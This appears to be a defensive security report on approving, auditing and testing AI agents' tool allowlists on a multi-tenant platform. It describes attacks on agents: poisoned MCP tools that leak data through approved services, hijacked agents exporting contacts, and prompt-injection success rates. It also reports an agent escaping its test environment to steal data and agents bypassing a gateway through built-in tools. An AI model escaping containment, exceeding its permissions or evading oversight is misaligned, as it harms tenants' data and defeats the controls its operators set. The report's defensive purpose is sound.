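A matching fingerprint shows only that the tool's definition has not changed. The server's operator could still rewrite the code behind it. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, gives the example of a server that loads its code from an outside network, and an attacker who replaces the files there after the review.

*ETDI* (2025) proposes that the supplier sign each tool definition and include a hash of the formal description of the service behind the tool, so that a change to the service's interface requires a new approval. But a harmful change to the service's code would not require one if the interface stayed the same.

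Even a signature on the exact code proves only who published it. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) describes a signed tool that read documents correctly but kept data from earlier calls and hid it in later requests to an approved service. MCPGuard-Dynamic, a defence from Meta that limits which destinations a tool can reach, blocked a direct transfer to an unlisted address in every trial but never stopped the leak through the approved service. Among 91 variants of the attack, a destination list of this kind stopped all 71 that sent data to the attacker's own server but none of the 20 that used a permitted server.

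Aun and colleagues' remedy runs each call in fresh copies of the tool that contain only the data each destination may see. They detected no leaks in 153 attack runs, while the alternatives they tested leaked in 5.9% to 74.5% of runs. A call that needed a single copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds.

Keeping data from earlier calls is especially dangerous on a multi-tenant platform, where one long-running tool process might serve tenant 7 and then tenant 8. Running a separate copy of each tool server for each tenant limits any leak to one tenant's data. For servers it runs itself, the platform can also record a hash of the installed code and require approval for any change to it. The platform can't see the code on an outside supplier's server, so it has to keep the credential narrow and send the server as little data as possible.

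### Who may approve

The tenant decides what happens to its data. The tool's owner, the team that builds or connects the tool, decides whether the tool behaves as described in its allowlist entry. The platform decides anything that affects more than one tenant. Some changes need approval from all three. The platform may refuse a change that a tenant wants, but it shouldn't approve access to a tenant's data on the tenant's behalf.

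The person who requests a change can't be one of its approvers. On the hypothetical platform, tenant 7's support manager owns the support agent's entries, so if the manager wants a new tool, somebody else at tenant 7 has to approve it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say organisations should prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges. An agent can draft a request, but a person has to submit it.

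The same restriction should apply to systems that repair faults automatically. At Composio, the attacker registered malicious tool definitions after gaining access to such systems. A repair system may suspend a tool or propose a fix, but it should not be able to add tools or lift a suspension.

The platform should enforce the approval rules in software, not only in a written policy. Only one service should be able to write to the allowlists, and it should accept an edit only if the required approvers have signed that exact edit. Approvers should sign with a hardware key or something equally hard to copy. If clicking an emailed link were enough, an agent with access to an approver's mailbox could approve its own request.

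### From the request to rollback

1. **Request.** The requester names the agent, the exact calls it needs, the reason and an end date.
2. **Difference.** The platform computes *D* from the allowlist and the credentials, without relying on the requester's description. *Approve the action, not the AI agent* recommends showing approvers the literal values before and after, because a summary written by a model could mislead them.
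3. **Risk class.** The most dangerous call in *D* determines the class. The platform should compare the new list with the one that existed at the last full review, or someone could get a large expansion approved as a series of small ones.
4. **Review.** The approvers remove whatever the task doesn't need and sign the result. If anyone edits the list before the platform applies the change, the signatures no longer count, because the approvers judged a different starting point.
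5. **Test.** On a dummy tenant, the operators try a call that should now work and one just outside the new limit. They also try to reach a second dummy tenant's data. These tests need real enforcement, not AWS's log-only mode.
6. **Limited release.** The change starts with one agent and a low quota. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners similarly advise organisations to increase an agent's access in phases.
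7. **Expiry.** The gateway stops accepting the entry on its end date without waiting for anyone to remove it. Microsoft warns that temporary access without an expiry mechanism becomes permanent in practice.
8. **Rollback.** The platform restores the previous signed list and cancels any tokens that carry the added scope.

Rolling back a change ends the new access but can't retrieve data the agent has already sent. It can also bring back an old tool version with a known flaw, so operators have to check the previous list before restoring it. Microsoft advises teams to practise recovery the same way they test features.

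### Risk classes and time limits

The hypothetical platform might use the classes below. The 30-minute duration for emergencies comes from Hartman's broker proposal, CB4A. The other durations are judgements, though the 90-day limit fits AWS's advice to review tool permissions every quarter.

| Class | Typical change | Who approves | Longest duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowing | Remove a tool or lower a limit | Nobody, but the entry's owner gets a notice | No limit |
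| Definition only | Reword a description without changing the tool's function | Tool's owner | Until the definition changes again |
| Low | Read one more field about the customer on the open case | Tenant | 90 days |
| Medium | Let the agent change a record | Tenant and tool's owner | 90 days |
| High | Export in bulk, move money, add an outside destination or remove an approval step | Two people at the tenant, and the tool's owner | 14 days |
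| Cross-tenant | Edit a template or a tool that several tenants use | Two platform staff and the tool's owner, then each tenant for its own list | 14 days for a trial, then 90 |
| Emergency | Temporarily widen one agent's access during an outage | One person at the tenant and one at the platform | 30 minutes |

Reading data can be risky. *Approve the action, not the AI agent* puts bulk customer exports in the same class as reading payroll or health data, and recommends a policy check or human review for that class.

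CB4A's three tiers look similar but cover a different decision. CB4A approves low-risk requests automatically in under 10 milliseconds. For moderate-risk requests, it sends a notification to a person's device and refuses the request if nobody answers within five minutes. For high-risk requests, the person must also use a second factor, such as a hardware key. Hartman sends each request to someone who understands the agent, normally its owner or the team responsible for it.

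Each of these decisions gives an agent one short-lived credential, but an allowlist entry applies to every call until the entry expires. If the support agent handles 50 cases a day, a mistaken 90-day entry could allow 4,500 calls. A mistaken CB4A approval lasts only as long as its token, which is 60 seconds in the draft's example. The five-minute deadline makes sense while an agent waits for an answer, but reviewers of a lasting change may need several days. In both cases, a request that nobody answers by the deadline should be refused.

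CB4A loads its rules from a versioned store, but the draft has no procedure for approving changes to those rules. A platform that adopts it therefore needs approval for rule changes as well as for individual actions. The support agent's email entry already requires approval for each message, and removing that requirement would be a high-risk allowlist change.

### Approval fatigue

People who approve many requests tend to stop reading them, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of those prompts probably concern safe commands, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness.

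Anthropic's tests with dangerous commands are better evidence. According to Hyrax, the human testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and didn't get worse over time. The gap is too large to dismiss, although Anthropic has an interest in the result because it supports the company's decision to let the classifier replace most prompts.

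Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before it starts work, and infers that they read plans carefully. But users may have rejected most of those plans because they wanted something else rather than because they spotted a danger. Still, a change to an allowlist resembles a plan more than a single prompt, because it comes up less often and the reviewer has time to think. These figures come from programming, so reviewers of lasting permissions might do better or worse.

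The evidence favours asking people fewer questions and reserving their attention for lasting changes. Suppose each of the hypothetical platform's 12 tools gets a reworded definition once a month. If all 40 tenants had to approve every change, the platform would send 12 × 40 = 480 requests a month. If the tools' owners review the definitions first, they make 12 decisions a month, and tenants get a request only when a change affects their data or adds calls.

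An automated classifier can reject or flag bad requests, but it shouldn't approve expansions. The one in Anthropic's tests missed 116 dangerous commands, and a bad expansion that a classifier misses stays in force for weeks.

Hartman suggests limiting how many requests an agent can send, forcing a pause after a run of approvals, and occasionally presenting a harmless request as suspicious to check whether the approver is paying attention. The platform could also directly measure how many bad requests approvers let through by sending them requests they should refuse, for a dummy tenant where approval would have no effect.

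### Emergency changes

Most emergencies call for less access, so the platform should let any operator or automatic monitor suspend a tool immediately. Lifting the suspension requires the usual approval.

Sometimes an agent needs more access quickly. For example, if tenant 7's ticketing system fails on a Sunday, its support agent may need to email customers about urgent orders without separate approval for each message. Hartman's emergency procedure requires two people, records everything, ends after 30 minutes by default and must be reviewed afterwards. Hartman includes it partly because organisations under pressure otherwise create undocumented ways around their controls.

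On the hypothetical platform, one of the two approvers should come from the tenant and the other from the platform. They can extend the change only by approving it again. Emergency edits to a template should only narrow it, because a mistake in a hurried expansion could affect 40 tenants before anyone notices it.

### Tenant 7 asks to export contacts

Suppose tenant 7 recalls a faulty kettle. Its support manager wants the support agent to list the buyers who haven't replied each weekday, so that staff can phone them, and requests a contact-export tool. The table shows the entry the manager requested, which the reviewers reject, and the version they approve.

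| | Requested | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and version | export_contacts, any version | export_contacts 1.2, with its fingerprint |
| Records | All contacts | Buyers of the recalled kettle who haven't replied, at most 500 |
| Fields | All | Name, phone number and order number |
| Destination | Any address | One folder in tenant 7's own storage |
| What the agent receives | The contacts | The number of rows |
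| Credential | Token with contacts.all | Token with contacts.export.recall |
| Approval for each export | No | Yes |
| Expiry | None | 14 days |

Both versions raise the number of tenant-tool pairs that a hijacked agent can reach from four to five, so we have to compare the contents of *D* to tell which version is safer. If tenant 7 has 20,000 contacts, the requested version would let a hijacked agent send all of them anywhere in one call. The approved version would let it create, but not read, a file of up to 500 people.

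The reviewers must also consider how the new tool combines with the others. The fifth tool adds four pairs to the six the agent already had. In the requested version, two of the new pairs are dangerous, because the agent could export contacts and then send them in an email or a ticket reply to an attacker who poses as a customer. In the approved version, the export gives the agent only a row count to send.

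This change is high-risk, so two people at tenant 7 other than the support manager approve it, along with the team that maintains the tool. That team must also confirm that the recall scope exists. If the contact service offers only contacts.all, a thief with the token could still take all 20,000 contacts. The team would then have to build a narrower tool or refuse the request.

The operators test the entry on a dummy tenant with 501 matching buyers and confirm that the tool rejects a request to export them all. They then allow a single export for tenant 7 and have the support manager check the file before the daily exports begin. The entry expires after 14 days, but the exported files remain, so the approval should also specify who deletes them.

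### The same edit in a template

An engineer might think the export tool is useful for everyone and add it to the template for support agents, even though only tenant 7 has a kettle to recall. The same lines would then create 40 entries, one per tenant. With the limits that tenant 7 first requested, and 20,000 contacts per tenant, hijacked agents could reach 800,000 contacts. Even the approved limits would allow 40 × 500 = 20,000 records in each round of exports.

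Copying the entry could break the separation between tenants. If the engineer also copied the address of tenant 7's storage folder, the export tool would try to write every tenant's contacts there. Those writes should fail with separate credentials but would succeed with a shared one.

The platform should therefore reject the template edit and keep the entry on tenant 7's list. If other tenants later want exports, the platform can offer an optional entry that takes the storage folder from the tenant's verified identity. Two platform staff and the tool's owner approve the offer, and a few tenants try it for 14 days before the rest get the usual choice. A tenant that doesn't answer keeps its old list.

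A template edit can be just as dangerous without adding a tool. Changing "customer on the open case" to "customer" lets 40 support agents read every customer's record. Reviewers could easily miss this in the text of the edit, but the computed difference would show it.

### NIST controls and government guidance

An auditor may want to match this procedure to NIST SP 800-53, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue of security controls. The control on configuration changes, reproduced in CSF Tools' *CM-3*, requires an organisation to decide which changes need approval, consider their effects on security and privacy, and keep records. CM-5, explained in STIGViewer's *Access Restrictions for Change*, allows only qualified and authorised people to make changes. The table compares these controls with the 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners.

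| Part of the procedure | NIST SP 800-53 control | Agencies' guidance on agents |
|---|---|---|
| List the changes that need approval and record decisions | CM-3, Configuration Change Control | Log and audit changes to privileges |
| Compute the difference | CM-4, Impact Analyses | Classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility |
| Remove what the task doesn't need | AC-6, Least Privilege | Give agents the minimum privileges for the task |
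| Separate requesters from approvers | AC-5, Separation of Duties | Separate roles, and stop agents from changing their own privileges |
| Let one service write the lists | CM-5, Access Restrictions for Change | Use constraints that agents can't override |
| Require two approvers for templates | CM-5(4), Dual Authorization | Set approval rules outside the agent |
| Test before release | CM-3(2), Testing, Validation, and Documentation of Changes | Try agents in a sandbox first |
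| Suspend altered tools | CM-3, monitoring of changes | Allow only approved tools and versions, and verify them regularly |

CM-3 lets each organisation choose which changes it controls, so an organisation could follow it and still miss a poisoned tool description. The NSA warns that a trusted MCP server can often change its capabilities or its access to data without a new approval. The platform's list of controlled changes should therefore name tool definitions.

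The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data. A strict reading of that advice rules out exporting customers' phone numbers. The approved entry is easier to defend because the agent starts the export without seeing the contacts, but a cautious tenant could have an employee run the report and leave the agent's allowlist unchanged.

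## Auditing allowlists and testing the separation of tenants

An approved allowlist protects a tenant only if the gateway enforces it, the agent's credential permits nothing more, and no call reaches another tenant's data. To check these conditions, an auditor needs a record of each allowlist change and each tool call.

### A change record and a call record

Suppose tenant 7's kettle recall goes ahead, and the platform adds the contact-export tool to the support agent's allowlist on 1 December. The change record might look like this.

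| Field | Change record |
|---|---|
| Change | chg-412 |
| Tenant and agent | tenant-7, agent/5c20 |
| Policy version | 18 before, 19 after |
| Old entry | None |
| New entry | export_contacts 1.2, with its fingerprint; at most 500 buyers of the recalled kettle; one storage folder; approval for each export |
| Credential | Adds the scope contacts.export.recall |
| Requester | user-3102, tenant 7's support manager |
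| Approvers | user-3055 and user-3190 at tenant 7, and the contact tool's owner |
| Reason | Staff need to phone buyers who haven't replied |
| Expiry | 15 December 2026 |

The next morning the agent runs an export, and the gateway writes a call record.

| Field | Call record |
|---|---|
| Call | call-88213, 2 December 2026, 09:02:11 UTC |
| Tenant | tenant-7, from the token's issuer |
| User and agent | user-3381, agent/5c20 |
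| Tool | export_contacts 1.2 |
| Arguments | Row limit of 500, and a keyed hash of the rest |
| Policy version | 19 |
| Credential reference | Token number 4d70c2 |
| Decision | Allowed, with approval apr-977 from user-3055 |
| Data reached | 212 rows from tenant 7, none from any other tenant |

The policy version links the two records. An investigator can start from a suspicious call, look up version 19 and find out who approved it. If an approval was a mistake, the operators can list every call the agent made under it.

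The call record has most of the fields that Kasselman and colleagues set as a minimum. They also want the log to include any risk assessment that influenced a decision, and any later revocations and their causes. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds the approval number and hashes of the tool definitions the model was given.

The gateway should write each call record in two parts, one before the call and one after. Sharif (2026), who proposes a log format in *Agent Audit Trail*, points out that a log written only afterwards can't show that a check came first. The format requires the earlier record for any action that a policy decision refuses and, in high-risk systems, for any permitted action that changes something outside the agent. The later part adds the result. If it is missing, either the call never finished or the logging stopped, and someone should find out which.

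Listing the tables a query touched is not enough for the "data reached" field. The log that Baig and colleagues built for their hotel system lists those tables but not the filter each query applied. If a manager may see three hotels, the log doesn't show whether a query was for the wrong one. The tool server should therefore count the returned rows by tenant and log those counts.

Logging every call takes little storage. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* uses 512 bytes per event as an illustration. At that size, if each of the hypothetical platform's 120 agents makes 500 calls a day, with two records per call, the log grows by about 61 megabytes a day.

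Auditors have no finished standard for checking these records. Sharif's draft expires in February 2027 unless someone renews it, and *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) is at a similarly early stage. In October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* still listed single-agent and multi-agent systems only as proposed use cases.

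### Keeping secrets out of the log

A log that contains working credentials is another credential store, usually with weaker protection. Kasselman and colleagues recommend logging a token's number or hash instead of the token.

Keeping secrets out of logged arguments is harder than keeping tokens out of the log, because a customer may paste a password into a ticket and the agent may then copy it into a search. The sample record keeps the row limit readable, since an investigator will want to see it, and hashes the other arguments. It records the number of exported contacts but not the contacts themselves.

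A flaw in Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which helps companies run their cloud systems, shows what an outsider could learn from detailed activity data. According to daily.dev's *Azure SRE Agent flaw lets outsiders silently eavesdrop on enterprise cloud operations*, anyone with a valid account at any organisation could listen to another customer's live activity stream, including users' prompts, commands with their full arguments, and credentials. A stored log of the same data would give an intruder months of it at once.

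Operators can test their own log by sending an invented password through a dummy agent and then searching the log for it.

### Hash chains and separate custody

An attacker who can edit the log can hide a theft. A hash chain makes edits visible by including each record's predecessor in its hash:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *r*ᵢ),

where *r*ᵢ is the record, *H* is a hash function, and ‖ means that the platform joins the two strings. The first record uses a fixed starting value. If someone alters record 50, its hash no longer matches, and correcting that hash would change every later one. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple program that recomputes the chain and reports the first mismatch.

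The chain doesn't protect against someone who can rewrite the whole log, because they can recompute all the hashes. Deleting the most recent records also leaves a valid chain. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a paper about robots controlled by language models, therefore describes signing the latest hash at intervals or storing it with a separate service. The longer the interval, the more recent history an attacker could change without immediate detection. With an interval of an hour, a short attack could begin and end before the platform signed or stored another hash.

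The hypothetical platform could keep one hash chain per tenant and send each tenant its latest hash every minute and after each high-risk call. Tenants could then check their own logs without seeing anyone else's.

Hartman requires the log to be outside the reach of both the component that approves requests and the one that delivers credentials. The gateway needs permission to add records but not to change or delete them. Different staff should administer the log and the gateway, since one person who controlled both could make a change and remove the evidence. The agent shouldn't write its own records, because an attacker who hijacks it could control what they contain.

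A customer may have a legal right to have personal data erased, which conflicts with a log that nobody can edit. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that encrypts the personal parts of each record and can clear them later while leaving the row and the chain intact.

A hash chain can't reveal a call that nobody recorded. To find such calls, an auditor has to compare the platform's log with the logs of the outside services.

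### The cost of stopping when logging fails

Refusing service whenever the log is unavailable, as Hartman and Muruaga require, can delay a lot of work. If 40 support agents each handle 50 cases in an eight-hour day, an hour without logging delays 250 cases. An attacker who can crash the log can also stop all 120 agents.

A reasonable compromise is to let the gateway queue log records on its own disk for up to five minutes. The queue has to be short because an attacker who controls the gateway could delete it. During that time agents could still read the customer record for an open case, but the gateway would refuse exports, refunds and emails. Hartman makes a similar exception when the approval service fails, but not when the log does.

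### Comparing four accounts of one agent's access

With the records in place, the auditor can compare four things for each agent:

1. **Approved:** the entries in the signed change records.
2. **Configured:** the list that the running gateway enforces, which may differ from the file engineers think it uses.
3. **Permitted by the credential:** the permissions that the outside service has attached to it, plus a harmless test call just beyond them.
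4. **Used:** the calls in the gateway's log and in the outside service's own log.

The first three should match, and the agent's actual use should fall within them.

The comparison has to include the running system because written descriptions stop matching it over time. Baig and colleagues' software relied on a hand-written list describing the database's tables. When the team began checking the list against the live database, they found three wrong entries, one of which had let the tools receive deleted records.

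Suppose an auditor examines tenant 12's support agent, which is allowed to make refunds of up to $50. There is a mismatch at every step.

| Step | What the auditor finds | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | The owner of the email entry left in September, so nobody answers for it | A new owner confirms that the agent needs email, or the platform removes the tool |
| Configured | The gateway allows refunds of up to $500, and no change record explains why | Restore the $50 limit and close the route by which someone edited the list |
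| Permitted by the credential | It allows refunds of any size and changes to bank details | Replace it with a credential for refunds only, with a limit at the payment provider if possible |
| Used | The payment provider lists 34 refunds, but the gateway's log has 31 | Revoke the credential and investigate the other three |

The auditor should deal with the last row first. Three refunds without a call record suggest that someone is using the credential directly, and lowering the gateway's limit would not stop that. The cause may also be innocent, such as a retry that the provider counted twice. Matching the refunds by token number should identify the cause, but the credential should stay revoked until then.

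The auditor also has to list every refund above $50 issued since the limit changed. The gateway allowed those calls, so they look normal in its log even though nobody approved them.

### Refusal tests with marked records

Comparing records can miss a fault that nobody has triggered yet, such as a tool that would return another tenant's data if an agent asked for it. To look for these faults, the operators can add an invented customer to each tenant's data, with a unique random string in the name. A test agent for tenant 7 then tries to access tenant 12's invented customer. The operators should use the server's log to determine whether it succeeded, as in Baig and colleagues' experiment.

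The random string can also reveal leaks that the tester didn't plan for. A scanner can look for tenant 12's string in tenant 7's search results, cached answers, conversation summaries and outgoing email. It won't find data that a tool has encrypted or a model has reworded.

Tests of tools that change data or send messages should touch only the marked customer, whose email address belongs to the platform. Tenants need to know about these invented customers so they can exclude them from totals and mailing lists.

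The order of each pair of tenants matters, because tenant 7 reading tenant 12's data is a different fault from tenant 12 reading tenant 7's. The hypothetical platform has 40 × 39 = 1,560 ordered pairs, so testing 12 tools for each pair requires 18,720 refusal tests. At one test per second, the full set takes over five hours, which is feasible occasionally but too slow for every change. Outside services may also limit or charge for the calls.

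A smaller set of tests can still cover every tenant and tool each night. On the first night, each tenant tries to reach the next tenant on the list with each of the 12 tools, and the last tenant tries to reach the first, for a total of 40 × 12 = 480 tests. On the second night, each tenant tries to reach the one two places along, and so on. After 39 nights, the platform has run all 18,720 tests.

Most serious faults would appear on the first night, including a tool that has lost its tenant filter, a credential that opens every tenant and a tenant whose data is open to everyone. A fault that affects only one pair could take up to 39 nights to find, and 20 on average. The operators should test the pairs most likely to have such a fault every night. Tenants 3, 7 and 12, which the consultant manages, form six ordered pairs. Testing them adds 72 tests, which should use an account with the same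 entitlement as the consultant's.

Some changes require a larger batch of tests. Each new version of a tool has to be tested on all 1,560 ordered tenant pairs. Adding a 41st tenant creates 80 more pairs, which require 960 tests.

Operators should send each test through the gateway and then directly to the outside service with the same credential, as someone who stole the credential would. This doubles the number of calls. They should also run some tests for two tenants at the same time, because faults in caches and reused connections may appear only then.

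### Positive tests

A broken tool that returns nothing to anyone passes every refusal test. Each tenant's agents should therefore also use every tool each night to read or act on their own marked customer record. This adds 480 tests that should succeed.

A test that attempts a forbidden call should pass only if the call is denied, not if it fails or times out, and Sharif's format distinguishes these outcomes. Some tools filter out forbidden rows instead of refusing the call, so the correct result is empty. Only a positive test, which requests rows the caller is allowed to see, can then distinguish a working filter from an empty database. Baig and colleagues ran such a test by giving their system an unrelated user's entitlement, and it returned that user's rows and no others.

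Refusal tests need a valid credential from another tenant. In the Azure SRE Agent case, the service checked that a token was genuine but not whether its holder belonged to the customer's organisation. The service would have passed a test with a forged token, but a test with a real token from another organisation would have exposed the flaw.

The tests themselves can be faulty. Baig and colleagues found that one of their older checks recorded the same result whatever the database returned, so it could never fail. Operators can find such checks by switching off the tenant filter on a separate copy of the system and seeing which tests still pass.

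### Testing fixed rules and model behaviour separately

A gateway or database filter should return the same result for the same request every time. Apart from timing faults, one test shows how a fixed rule handles a case until the code, configuration or data changes. But operators can only estimate how often a language model attempts a forbidden call.

Kodathala's results show why it is a mistake to combine model refusals with gateway results. In tests of 15 models against eight attack scenarios, refusal rates among the fully tested models ranged from 38% to 100%, and the most expensive model refused only half the attacks. With the gateway in place, no attack succeeded against any of them. The next release of each model may change its refusal rate but should not change the gateway's result.

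A test report should list forbidden attempts separately from actual leaks. Baig and colleagues at first counted trials in which the tools couldn't return another hotel's data as evidence that the model had resisted the attack. They then recalculated the rates using only trials in which an attack could have worked.

Even a long run of clean trials leaves some room for doubt about a model. If each independent trial leaks with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no leaks in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate consistent with the result at 95% confidence:

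*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

After 300 trials with no successful attack, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%. At that rate, an attacker who sends 100 poisoned tickets has a 63% chance of at least one success. Lowering the upper limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials with no successful attack.

The formula also assumes that future attacks resemble the tested ones. A real attacker changes the wording after each failure and, once something works, can use it on all 40 tenants. The trials may not be independent either, since 30 repeats of ten prompts reveal little about an eleventh prompt. Tests of model behaviour help with choosing a model and predicting how many refusals will appear in the log, but they can't establish that tenants are separate.

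### How quickly attackers use a credential

Recent attacks suggest that these checks have to run very often, because an attacker can need only minutes. Many of the recent attacks used ARTEX, an open-source program released in July 2026 for authorised security testing, which uses language models to plan and carry out attacks. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* reports that in a case Microsoft investigated, an agent went from searching GitHub for leaked secrets to stealing data in five minutes. In one of Google's cases, attackers took 15 minutes to get from a compromised account to deep access.

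The FBI warned on 13 November that some intrusions had gone from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*.

Other attackers took longer. Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities* describes an intruder who used one stolen program account to explore a company's cloud for about 15.5 hours. A second account then attempted more than 150 destructive or credential-related operations in 35 minutes. *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* reports a case at Barracuda in which an attacker started with one unused cloud key and reached about ten cloud accounts in 44 hours before anyone noticed.

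The table shows the chance that a regularly scheduled check would fall within each of these periods if the attack began at a random moment.

| Time available to notice | Check every 5 minutes | Hourly check | Daily check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Certain | 8% | 0.3% |
| 15 minutes | Certain | 25% | 1% |
| 3 hours | Certain | Certain | 13% |
| 15.5 hours | Certain | Certain | 65% |
| 44 hours | Certain | Certain | Certain |

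These attack times aren't typical. Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) stresses that the five-minute theft was a single observed case, and International Business Times Australia's *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* notes that the FBI's figure describes the fastest intrusions. But the platform still has to plan for fast attacks, because one is enough to lose a tenant's data.

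Errors don't slow such an attacker much. In the five-minute case, a batch of requests failed because the agent had used the wrong version of Microsoft's interface, but the agent succeeded with the right version about 28 seconds later. This detail comes from Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets*, which presents the view of GitGuardian, a seller of tools for finding leaked secrets. In GitGuardian's own test, an ARTEX agent began looking for secrets within 6 to 13 seconds and found eight of the nine planted.

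Even a check every five minutes might catch the fastest attack only as it ends, and a person would still have to respond. The platform therefore needs alarms that suspend an agent automatically. Slower reviews are still worthwhile because they remove access before an attacker finds it. GitGuardian retested secrets that had been valid in 2022 and found that more than 64% still worked in January 2026, though even a yearly review should have caught most of them.

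### When to check and when to review

For the hypothetical platform, this suggests the following schedule.

| Check | How often |
|---|---|
| The list the gateway enforces against the latest approved version | Every minute |
| Outside services' logs against the gateway's call records | As soon as the logs arrive, and at least hourly |
| What each credential permits | Daily, and after any change to it |
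| Refusal and positive tests | Nightly, and before releasing a changed tool |
| Tests of model behaviour | Before changing the model or its instructions |
| Review by each entry's owner | Every 90 days |

Software can do every check except the last, which is whether the agent still needs the access. Reviewing 120 agents over 13 weeks means about nine reviews a week.

Some changes call for a review before the next scheduled one. When an entry's owner leaves, a new owner should confirm the entry within a few days, or the gateway should suspend it. When an agent's task changes, the owner should write a new list based on the new task, because adding tools to the old list keeps permissions the agent no longer needs.

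After an incident, operators should revoke the exposed credentials, then review every agent that uses the same tool, template or credential store.

The review should also include systems outside the usual inventory. WorkOS, which sells sign-in software to developers, lost customer data when a researcher's ARTEX agent escaped from its test environment. The agent got in through an internal sales tool on an old platform. According to Help Net Security, the tool accepted a predictable credential meant for local development, nothing limited bulk extraction, and monitoring didn't flag the activity. In response, WorkOS cut off internet access to all its internally developed tools.

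### Alarms

Five alarms cover the main ways in which separation can fail.

| Alarm | What triggers it | Innocent cause to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| One credential used for two tenants | A token number appears with two tenants, or the returned rows belong to another tenant | Records that tenants have agreed to share |
| Call outside the gateway | An entry in an outside service's log has no call record | Late logs or retries |
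| Decoy credential used | Any use at all | A backup or inventory job that reads the whole store |
| Burst of decryptions | More decryptions than tool calls in the same minute | Planned replacement of encryption keys |
| Edit without approval | The gateway's list doesn't match the latest signed version | A new version that is still loading |

Microsoft and GitGuardian also advise looking for one source that signs in as several program accounts. The gateway on the hypothetical platform does this constantly, so the alarm has to exclude only the gateway. The alarm should track credentials rather than network addresses, because attackers change addresses often.

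Calls outside the gateway can come from an agent's built-in tools as well as from a stolen credential. When Kodathala tested two agent programs with their built-in shell, file and web tools still switched on, the model used those tools for the sensitive action and never went through the gateway.

Decoy credentials probably give the clearest warning. Microsoft found that decoys detected ARTEX accurately and reduced the attack traffic that reached real systems, according to @IT's *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖*, a Japanese account of Microsoft's analysis. Attackers are likely to try a decoy soon after stealing it. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* describes a campaign, detected through Amazon's decoys, in which agents tested each stolen key and added the working ones to a shared pool. Hartman recommends placing decoys at the outside services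 as well as in the credential store.

The platform should count suspicious events across all its tenants, because each tenant may see only a few. In October, attackers tried to sign in to more than 2,250 customers of ConnectWise, which sells software to IT support companies. @IT reports over 151,000 failed sign-ins, peaking at 2,900 a minute. That averages about 67 per customer, which a single customer might overlook. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* reports that the security company Huntress identified at least 162 compromised customers.

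A patient attacker can stay below a rate limit. The intruder who explored a company's cloud for 15.5 hours completed just over 300 successful operations, or about one every three minutes. An alarm for bursts of activity would probably miss this, but a decoy or a call without a matching record could still reveal the attacker.

Suspending one agent stops only one of 120, so the platform can do it automatically for most alarms. If someone uses a decoy from the store, or there is a burst of decryptions, an attacker may control the store itself. The platform should then stop the affected store process from decrypting anything and call a person. Operators should also trigger each alarm on purpose every month and measure how long the suspension takes. If it takes more than five minutes, the fastest attack described here would already have reached the data.
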